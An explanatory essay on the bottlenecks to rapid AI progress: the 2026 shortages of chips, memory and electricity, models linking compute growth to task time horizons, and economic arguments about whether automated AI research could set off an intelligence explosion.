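A new factory for logic dies, the processors in AI chips, takes two to four years to build, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. AI companies long avoided that wait by outbidding smartphone makers for space on existing production lines. Little of that space is left, because production of AI computing power is growing more than threefold a year. The chipmaker TSMC went from using about 70 per cent of its capacity for one of its most advanced processes in early 2025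 to about 100 per cent by the end of the year, partly by postponing maintenance.

**Memory.** New memory factories also take years to build. The total bandwidth of the memory in AI chips has grown more than fourfold a year, and manufacturers have met the demand by converting production lines from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory, which takes three to four times as much silicon per gigabyte. The price of some ordinary memory rose more than 600 per cent in 2025, and analysts expected the shortage to shrink the 2026 market for personal computers by 11 per cent and the market for smartphones by 13 per cent.

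**Packaging.** Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging capacity in 2025. That leaves little capacity for AI companies to win by outbidding other buyers, so the only way to relieve a shortage is to build more, as TSMC has done. Packaging held back AI chip production in 2023. By 2026, analysts described supply as tight but easing.

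A large data centre usually takes one to two years to build. xAI built its Colossus site in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion, with a capacity of more than 1.5 gigawatts, is likely to take four to five years. Companies shorten the wait by switching on each building as they finish it. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

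**Electricity.** Epoch allows two to three years to build a large power plant, although the largest American ones have historically taken two to six. Companies can save time by reopening closed plants, such as the one at Three Mile Island. They can also generate power on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection, but then they have to wait for generating equipment.

More efficient chips only partly offset the growing demand for electricity. Epoch gives two slightly inconsistent figures for how fast efficiency improves: 40 per cent a year and a doubling every 2.7 years. Nvidia's B200 chip from 2024, which Epoch uses as an example, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, which fits the slower rate of doubling every 2.7 years. If efficiency improves at that rate and the computing power added each year grows 2.5-fold, the electricity needed for each year's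 new chips still grows about 1.9-fold. AI data centres had reached tens of gigawatts of capacity by late 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State.

### The shortage of 2026

The main bottleneck has changed several times. CNAS reports that electricity was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, and that chips took its place in 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "Right now, again, it's chips." In May, CNAS found that logic dies and memory were the parts of chip production in shortest supply, and it expected the shortage to last at least until the end of the year. TSMC's chief executive thought that supply would not meet demand until 2027, and SK Hynix's chief executive said that the memory shortage could last until 2030.

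These executives have reasons to talk up demand, and CNAS uses the shortage to argue against selling chips to China. Prices are better evidence of a shortage. Computing power usually gets cheaper as newer chips arrive, but Nvidia's H100, an older chip, cost more to rent in 2026 than it had several years earlier.

Caution among chipmakers caused much of the shortage. TSMC and the main memory manufacturers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though the AI boom had begun. They were wary because they had expanded after the pandemic to meet orders that turned out to be inflated. Repeated booms and busts have also cut the number of significant memory producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. The current limit on chip production therefore partly reflects earlier judgments about whether demand would last. Higher investment can raise that limit, but it takes years.

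An expected shortage of one input can also prolong a shortage of another. As CNAS points out, a company that expects to lack electricity orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand, so there are too few chips when the electricity arrives.

Supply has nevertheless kept growing. According to Epoch's collection, Broadcom doubled the total computing power of the Google-designed chips it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026. It shipped about 65 per cent more chips, and the average chip was more powerful. This shows how much a large customer can gain during a general shortage, though one quarter doesn't establish a trend.

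### Three years at two speeds

Small differences in annual growth add up quickly. Epoch AI finds that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while the newer figure for growth in quarterly additions is 2.5-fold a year. If additions kept growing at that rate, growth in the total would eventually settle at 2.5-fold too. After three years, capacity would be 36 times as large at the faster rate and 16 times as large at the slower one. At the slower rate, it would take another eleven months to reach 36 times.

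Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what slower growth would do to METR's time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency improves only as fast as laboratories expand their compute for experiments. The result is a simple proportion:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

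The growth rate here is the logarithm of the annual growth factor, so halving a rate of 3.3-fold a year gives 1.8-fold, the square root of 3.3. Going from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold is a 23 per cent reduction.

| | Compute grows 3.3-fold a year | Compute grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute after three years | 36 times | 16 times |
| Time for the horizon to double | 7 months | 9.1 months |
| A 10-hour horizon after three years | about 350 hours | about 150 hours |

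The table pairs the faster rate with the seven-month doubling time that METR measured for 2019 to 2025. At the faster rate, successors to an AI system that now succeeds at 10-hour tasks half the time could do two months of work, compared with a little under one month at the slower rate.

Whitfill and colleagues based their own forecast on OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. They expect AI to reach 50 per cent reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, four years later than if compute kept growing at its past rate. For 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Longer tasks and higher reliability are delayed more because AI reaches them later, after compute growth has slowed.

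They tested part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. Models trained with ten times the compute had horizons about 2.8 times as long. A straight line on logarithmic scales fitted the data well, though the trend flattened somewhat for the largest models. If that flattening is real, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

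The forecast is useful for estimating how much a compute shortage would slow AI progress, but it cannot show that a shortage would prevent a software intelligence explosion. This is because Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute is the only input limiting algorithmic progress, and they acknowledge that this assumption rules out such an explosion. When they add human researchers to the model in an appendix, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

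Recent history doesn't fit a strict proportion either, at least for the world's total compute. Since 2023, the horizon has doubled in much less than seven months, even though growth in new computing capacity fell from roughly sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold. Better training methods may explain the difference, or the leading laboratories' compute may have grown faster than the total.

The laboratories' compute can still grow faster than the world total. According to Epoch's collection, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their share rose from 25 to 75 per cent over three years while world capacity grew 16-fold, their compute would grow about 47-fold, more than if their share stayed constant and world capacity grew at the faster rate. However, they could triple their share only once, and they would have to outbid the companies that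 now use the rest.

Money may run short before any physical input does. Five large technology companies planned to invest almost $700 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure. If that grew 1.9-fold a year, it would reach $4.8 trillion in 2029, about 4 per cent of today's world output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the same companies' investment was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues list capital among the possible limits on compute, but also describe a loop in which AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more chips. Whether investment can keep growing at this pace depends on how much AI earns.

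### What AI could speed up

Chip design is the most promising place for AI to help, because most of the work happens on computers and a better design needs no new factory. Doubling the computation from each wafer would add as much computing power as doubling TSMC's production lines for AI chips. Engineers would still have to make and test the new chip, and a leading-edge wafer takes months to go through hundreds of sequential steps. A better logic die would also help less if memory were the scarcer part.

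AI would have a harder time speeding up factories. A major upgrade takes two years, including 12 to 18 months of waiting for equipment. Suppose delivery takes 15 months, and installing the machines and getting them to produce few faulty chips takes another nine. If AI halved those nine months, the upgrade would take 19.5 months instead of 24, and even eliminating them would leave 15. To shorten the wait for delivery, the equipment makers would have to expand too, including the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines.

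Permits for new factories and power stations can take as long as construction. American factories built between 2010 and 2020 took about 2.5 years to construct, while federal environmental reviews took about 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018. An AI system could prepare an application in an afternoon, but officials would still have to approve it. Governments could shorten this step without AI, and companies can apply for permits before they have raised the money.

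Epoch AI suggests that robots might speed up construction and that AI might improve project designs, but calls both ideas very speculative. Some of the usual delay is avoidable even with today's methods, since Colossus was built in 122 days, about a sixth of the two years Epoch considers typical for a project of that size. If AI made such speeds normal, companies would be waiting for chips and electricity instead of data centres.

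Any such help would also take time to reach the market. Most of the wafers that TSMC can produce in 2028 will come from factories that already exist or are already under construction. An AI breakthrough in 2027 could improve the chips on those wafers, but it would add few wafers before the end of the decade.

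## Whether inputs can replace or improve one another

The bottleneck argument treats each scarce input as a separate limit. In May 2024 a commenter called calebp objected, in the discussion below Harris's digest, that AI's inputs are not "independent bottlenecks". A lab short of data can develop algorithms that need less of it, or use compute to produce more. If its algorithms stop improving, it can keep scaling up data and compute. The commenter accepted that bottlenecks may exist and that finding them helps with forecasting, but denied that interactions between inputs count against a fast takeoff.

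The comment claims that plenty of one input can make up for a lack of another, as when a laboratory trains a larger model on the same scarce data. It also claims that one input can help produce another, as when the laboratory uses computing power to generate new training examples. In the bakery example, the bakers can partly make up for the lack of a second oven by packing the first more tightly, or end the shortage by earning enough to buy another. The difference matters because producing more of a scarce input raises the ceiling it sets, even if nothing can replace that input.

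### Making up for a shortage

The CES formula shows how much of one input it takes to make up for a loss of another. Suppose two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1. If one falls to 1/*n*, the other has to rise to

(2 − *n*^(−ρ))^(1/ρ)

to restore output.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Other input needed after a cut to a half | After a cut to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | impossible | impossible |
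| 0.7 | 2.7 times | impossible |
| 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | 2.24 times | 81 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 1.67 times | 2.8 times |

If one input is halved at σ = 0.5, adding more of the other can bring output arbitrarily close to its old level but never fully restore it. At the higher elasticities in the table, making up for a halving takes between 1.67 and 2.7 times as much of the other input. A laboratory that had coped with a halving would therefore learn little about how it would cope with a tenfold reduction.

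This weakens calebp's objection, because the shortages researchers routinely work around are mostly modest, and an explosion on fixed hardware would create a severe one. If progress became ten times as fast on the same chips, each unit of progress would get a tenth as much compute. By the formula, this speed-up would take 100 times the cognitive labour if σ = 1 and about 810 times if ρ = −0.2, and it would be impossible if σ = 0.7.

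calebp also pointed out that algorithms improve in several roughly independent ways, including better engineering, better architectures and better training settings. Whether this prevents a bottleneck depends on how the gains combine. Halving the number of calculations and doubling the speed of each one makes training four times as efficient. If either effort fails, the other still doubles efficiency.

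Cunningham and colleagues describe a less favourable case, in which training needs two processes and the total compute is the sum of what each uses. If each uses half of the compute and AI reduces one process's use by a factor of 100, training becomes only 1.98 times as efficient. Further progress then depends almost entirely on the other process, as in Amdahl's law. They think AI will probably improve some parts of training much more than others, producing "growth spurts" that end when the less improved parts use most of the compute. Some improvements also have low natural limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

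### New methods and alternative routes

Producers can usually replace a scarce input more easily if they have time to change their methods. Charles Jones (2003), in *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, proposed a production function with an elasticity of substitution below 1 in the short run and equal to 1 in the long run. He wanted to explain how growth could stay steady while computers became exponentially cheaper. In standard theory, this is possible only in the Cobb–Douglas case, which implies that capital earns a constant share of income. But capital's share drifts and fluctuates in many countries and industries.

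In related work, Jones explains how a long-run elasticity of 1 could arise. In his model, each idea is a way to produce something with a particular mix of inputs, and firms choose the best idea for the mix they have. If the quality of ideas follows a Pareto distribution, production becomes Cobb–Douglas once firms can choose among all of them. Under this distribution, doubling the quality standard always cuts the number of ideas that meet it by the same factor, so outstanding ideas are rare but never run out.

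For example, suppose a laboratory can use two research methods. For each unit of progress, the usual method takes 1 unit of compute and 1 of labour, and a compute-saving method takes 0.25 units of compute and 8 of labour. With 100 units of each input, the laboratory gets 100 units of progress from the usual method and only 12.5 from the compute-saving one. If automation raises labour to 3,200, the usual method still yields 100, but the compute-saving one now yields 400. Neither method allows one input to substitute for the other, yet switching methods makes progress four times as fast. Data from before the switch would suggest an elasticity of substitution of zero.

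In his Forethought note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson applies Jones's idea to AI research. A sudden influx of AI researchers would at first run short of compute, then reorganise research to make better use of abundant thinking. He suggests that fast-thinking systems could do this in days or weeks instead of years. That seems optimistic, because the laboratory would have to use scarce compute to test its new methods. There may also be no method to find that needs less compute, since the Pareto distribution is an assumption about undiscovered ideas.

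Some evidence suggests that thinking can partly replace experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. If such a system could reject half of a laboratory's planned experiments without losing any good ones, the laboratory would need half the compute for the same discoveries. Chan and colleagues still call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed.

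Davidson also argues that the CES formula, in which the scarcest input limits progress, may be the wrong model. Researchers might reach superintelligence by extrapolating from small experiments, designing better experiments, improving the software around a model or having AI systems generate their own training data. If any one of these routes needs little extra compute, the laboratory can take it, even if the other routes need much more.

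The argument is sound if the routes are real alternatives and at least one of them leads far enough. Four routes improve the odds much less if they all depend on the same condition. If each has an independent 20 per cent chance of avoiding the bottleneck, the probability that at least one succeeds is 59 per cent. If all four succeed or fail together because they depend on small experiments predicting large ones, the probability stays at 20 per cent. A route can also avoid the compute bottleneck and still end early, as when better software around a model brings quick gains that might then run out.

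Davidson's most extreme example, which he thinks comes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is that infinitely many AI researchers could work through a neural network's arithmetic by reasoning and so need no compute for experiments. He admits that this isn't feasible in practice, and takes it to show only that compute can't be strictly essential in the limit. Even that is doubtful, because AI researchers themselves run on computers, and doing the arithmetic by reasoning would take far more compute than running the network.

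### When inputs help produce one another

Cunningham and colleagues model the second half of calebp's objection by drawing AI progress as a network of arrows. Each arrow's strength is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. Economists also call this an elasticity, but it differs from the elasticity of substitution.

The main loop has three steps. More efficient algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems speed up research, and faster research makes algorithms more efficient. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of its arrows. With compute and human staff fixed, algorithmic progress accelerates if

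φ + *c* × *s* > 1

Here *c* is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability, and *s* is the effect of capability on the speed of research. As in the growth models, φ measures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is the yearly gain in efficiency divided by its current level, so if efficiency rises by 1 per cent, the yearly gain has to rise by more than 1 per cent for the growth rate to increase.

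Suppose φ = 0.4, *c* = 2 and *s* = 0.5, so that φ + *cs* = 1.4. Each doubling of efficiency then raises the growth rate by 32 per cent (2 to the power of 0.4). If *s* fell to 0.2, the total would be 0.8, and each doubling would lower the growth rate by 13 per cent. Better AI would still lead to better algorithms, but progress would slow.

A bottleneck does this by weakening one factor's influence on another. The table shows how *s* changes as AI labour grows and compute stays fixed, using the CES formula with equal weights on the two inputs.

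| AI labour, as a multiple of today's | *s* if σ = 0.5 | *s* if σ = 0.83 | *s* if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

In this example, acceleration ends when *s* falls to 0.3. That happens at 2.3 times today's AI labour if σ = 0.5 and at about 69 times if σ = 0.83, but never if σ = 1. So the same loop can produce a brief spurt, a long acceleration or an explosion, depending on how well labour replaces compute.

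More capable AI can earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues show that the effects of feedback loops like this one add up, so several loops that are each too weak to cause acceleration can cause it together.

To continue the example, suppose AI labour has reached 1,000 times today's level with σ = 0.83, so that *s* is 0.2. Dividing the strength of the algorithm loop by 1 − φ gives 0.67, on a scale where the threshold is still 1. Suppose also that each 1 per cent gain in capability raises revenue by only 0.1 per cent, and that the company spends the extra revenue on chips. If training compute affects capability as strongly as algorithms do, buying more of it adds 0.2. Buying more compute for experiments adds 0.27, because the effect of that compute on research rises to 0.8 as the effect of labour falls to 0.2. The total is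 1.13, which is above the threshold, so progress accelerates again.

The strongest argument for calebp's view is that a bottleneck strengthens the incentive to remove it, because an extra chip is worth more as compute becomes scarcer relative to labour. This argument doesn't require compute and labour to be good substitutes.

But passing the threshold doesn't mean progress will be fast. The revenue loop depends on chip factories and power stations, and Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be slower than the algorithm loop. They also note that most of the money AI companies spend currently comes from investors rather than customers. When they apply the model to a single company, they assume the company can buy more chips or data without raising prices much. But during a shortage like that of 2026, part of any extra revenue goes into higher prices instead of more chips.

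Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) developed the general theory behind these conditions in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5 per cent of tasks in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent a singularity if automation advances fast enough. The simulation is a good answer to the claim that one slow sector must prevent an explosion, but it doesn't establish that automation will advance fast enough.

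### How close research is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues estimated that research productivity would have to rise by 15 per cent for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The actual rise has been at most about 9 per cent. The 15 per cent comes from a product of three terms, which has to exceed 1:

returns to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms

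The returns to research are set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. The last term is 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency, or 4.5 points for each doubling. The required gain in research effort is therefore 1 divided by 6.5, or 0.15.

In other words, each doubling of efficiency has to at least double research effort. At 9 per cent per point, each doubling raises effort by just under 50 per cent. The loop still adds a good deal at this strength. If a laboratory doubled all its other research inputs, its algorithms would eventually be almost five times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, compared with twice as efficient if AI played no part in research.

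The threshold is only as reliable as the numbers behind it, and reasonable alternatives move it a long way.

| Assumption | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 15% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% |
| Returns to research are 1.9 | 8% |
| Research effort has grown fivefold a year, not threefold | 23% |
| Better algorithms add half as many points as assumed | 31% |

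Cunningham and colleagues include the tenfold rate in their own list of estimates, and at that rate the observed 9 per cent would be enough for acceleration. Chan and colleagues take three central estimates from Ho and Whitfill's work, of which 1.9 is the highest and 1.2 the lowest. Averaging the underlying estimates, they calculate that under full automation each doubling of efficiency would take 76 per cent as long as the last, making progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

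That calculation does not account for shortages of compute and data. Chan and colleagues also warn that the estimates may be too high because compute grew rapidly in the years they cover. Some of the apparent return to research may have come from the extra compute or depended on it, in which case returns would be lower with fixed hardware. For two of the three fields, the margin of error extends well below 1, and progress fades when returns are below 1. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true returns could be higher.

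The observed 9 per cent is also uncertain, because it assumes that AI made engineers at Anthropic four times as productive, as they reported. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over the same 16 index points would be only 4 per cent per point. But the rate may have risen recently. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the latest 8 points, it would be 17 per cent per point, which is above the threshold.

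Cunningham and colleagues conclude that acceleration is probably not yet self-sustaining but could become so soon. Chan and colleagues agree that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. The trend supports both conclusions, but the data aren't enough to show how far away the threshold is. Better figures would have to come from the AI companies, which don't publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

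### A reproduction number for improvements

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at a similar threshold by a different route. The model resembles an epidemic, in which each case has to cause more than one new case for the outbreak to grow. An improvement in AI has to lead to more than its own size in further improvement. Burtsev's reproduction number is

*R* = *χ* × *a* / *h*

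where *a* is how strongly better AI could speed up research, *χ* (chi) is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and integration into the next system, and *h* is how quickly further progress gets harder. (Burtsev writes *h* as σ.) If *a* = 3, *h* = 1.2 and half of the gain survives, *R* is 1.25 and improvements build on one another. If a shortage of reviewers or experiments lets only a third survive, *R* falls to 0.83 and their effects fade.

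In Burtsev's basic version, more compute speeds up progress without changing *R*, whereas Cunningham and colleagues find that a shortage of compute weakens the loop. The results differ because Burtsev assumes that compute multiplies the speed of all research, while in the CES formula compute becomes scarce relative to AI labour. Burtsev accepts that compute could also raise *R*, for example by letting a laboratory test more of its AI systems' ideas. The result that compute leaves *R* unchanged is therefore not evidence against a compute bottleneck.

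Burtsev's most useful addition is the delay between an improvement and its effect on the next system. An advantage can grow by at most a factor of *R* in each development cycle, however much compute a laboratory has. With *R* = 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the maximum is 2.25-fold a year. Halving the cycle raises it to about fivefold. Once research is fast enough, shortening the cycle therefore speeds up growth more than adding chips does.

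Laboratories can also improve one another's inputs. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 alone, and improvements at each add 0.4 to research at the other through publications, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1 that neither reaches alone. Someone who looked only at one company's figures could therefore wrongly conclude that industry-wide acceleration is impossible.

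In Burtsev's simulations, physical infrastructure can still delay the use of more capable systems after their software is ready. Progress also becomes harder as researchers near the limits of a given approach, which eventually brings *R* back below 1. A new approach can start another period of growth. Burtsev chose the parameters to illustrate different outcomes, and the dates are not forecasts.

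### What each replacement uses up

Replacing one input usually takes more of another, and several of the replacements that calebp and others suggest use computing power.

| Scarce input | Replacement | What the replacement uses |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Examples written by AI | Compute to write and check them |
| Training data | Algorithms that need less data | Research work and experiments |
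| Better algorithms | Larger training runs | Training compute and data |
| Human researchers | AI researchers | Compute to run them |
| Compute for experiments | AI predictions of which ideas will work | Compute for thinking |
| Compute of any kind | More chips | Money, factory capacity and time |

Each replacement may be worthwhile, but a laboratory can't make all of them at full scale with the same chips. If it uses 90 of its 100 units of research compute for experiments and then moves 30 of those to generating training data, it replaces a shortage of data with a shortage of compute, because it has a third less for experiments.

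The same trade-off applies to automated researchers. Suppose the laboratory starts with 90 units of compute for experiments and 10 for AI researchers, who do all the thinking, and then moves some from experiments to researchers. With equal weights in the CES formula, the speed of progress changes as follows.

| Units for AI researchers | Units for experiments | Speed if σ = 0.5 | Speed if σ = 1 |
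|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 60 | 1.14 | 1.63 |
| 70 | 30 | 0.64 | 1.53 |

If labour and experiments are strong complements, giving AI researchers 70 units of compute makes progress slower than it was at the start. Even with σ = 1, adding more researchers eventually slows progress. The earlier ceilings are too high when AI labour and experiments share the same chips, because they were calculated as if AI labour could grow without taking compute from experiments.

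OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100 per cent, it must have been at most 1 per cent at the start, and another increase of that size is impossible. Further growth in AI labour will have to come from more chips or from models that do more with each chip.

More efficient models could ease the whole compute budget. If each AI researcher needed a tenth of the compute, the laboratory could run ten times as many without giving up any experiments. More chips would have a similar effect. Because the inputs are connected, a shortage of one can worsen shortages of others, and more of one can ease them. This is why compute matters more than most inputs. A permanent shortage of human-written data would be much less serious if compute were plentiful, but plentiful data would do little to relieve a shortage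 of compute.

More compute and better algorithms cannot replace some inputs. They cannot make a five-year clinical trial finish in a month, though a good simulation might make some trials unnecessary. Regulatory approval and public trust also take time. calebp's objection works well for inputs that laboratories can produce inside a data centre, but much less well for trials, approval and trust.

### Does the argument prove too much?

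Another commenter on Harris's post, RobertM, argued that bottleneck reasoning would also rule out progress that AI has already made. Any difficult project depends on many components, yet AI systems have become far better than people at chess, Go and predicting the next word of a text. RobertM thinks intelligent search works by finding ways around obstacles.

Thorstad argues against the idea that growth will keep accelerating, while the examples refute a different claim, that a bottleneck must keep AI below the human level. Chess programs became superhuman without setting off a general explosion, and games are unusually free of bottlenecks because a computer can simulate them perfectly and score every attempt. Semiconductors are a fairer test, since making them takes many difficult components. Engineers overcame one obstacle after another for more than forty years, but transistor density grew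 at a steady rate, and only because the industry kept expanding its research effort. RobertM is right that people can find ways around bottlenecks, but the history of chips suggests that doing so can sustain progress without accelerating it.

RobertM also asked what evidence, short of an explosion, would persuade Thorstad. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold offers a possible answer. If several successive generations of models raised research productivity by clearly more than the threshold, with compute held fixed, that would be good evidence of acceleration. It still wouldn't show that the acceleration would last through the many more rounds that the singularity hypothesis requires.

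Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI argued in reply to Thorstad that standard growth models predict hyperbolic growth if AI can do most economically useful tasks and people can turn economic output into more AI workers. This holds even if ideas get much harder to find. With weaker assumptions, growth could still be up to ten times as fast as in today's richest economies. Sevilla thought Thorstad had confused a sudden takeoff with a slower one that is still hyperbolic.

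Thorstad answered that his paper is about a technological singularity, not an economic one. He also distinguished *accelerated* growth, which has jumped to a higher rate, from *accelerating* growth, whose rate keeps rising. An economy that grows by 10 per cent every year is growing exponentially, but its growth rate is constant. This was a fair correction to Sevilla, who had cited China's growth in the 2000s.

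Thorstad was less convincing when he called it "deeply misleading" to say that growth had accelerated for most of human history, preferring to describe a series of shifts from slower to faster kinds of growth. Greenblatt replied that such a series is itself acceleration over a long period. Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, questioned the distinction between the two singularities, since economists generally regard technological innovation as the main source of long-run growth.

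Sevilla's models are a strong reply to the argument that ideas get harder to find, but a weaker one to the bottleneck argument, because they assume that AI can take over most tasks and that output can buy more AI workers. Defenders of the bottleneck argument dispute both assumptions. When tasks are complements, as in Aghion and colleagues' model, automating most of them may only raise the limit on output, and growth becomes explosive only if the remaining tasks are automated quickly enough.

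Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, suggested using "singularity" for a claim stronger than "AI can do most economically useful tasks" but weaker than "AI can overpower humanity". His example was an economy that grows more than tenfold within a decade. That takes growth of about 26 per cent a year, which need not accelerate. A bottleneck that held growth to a constant rate would rule out Thorstad's singularity, but it would rule out Cotton-Barratt's only if it kept the rate below about 26 per cent.
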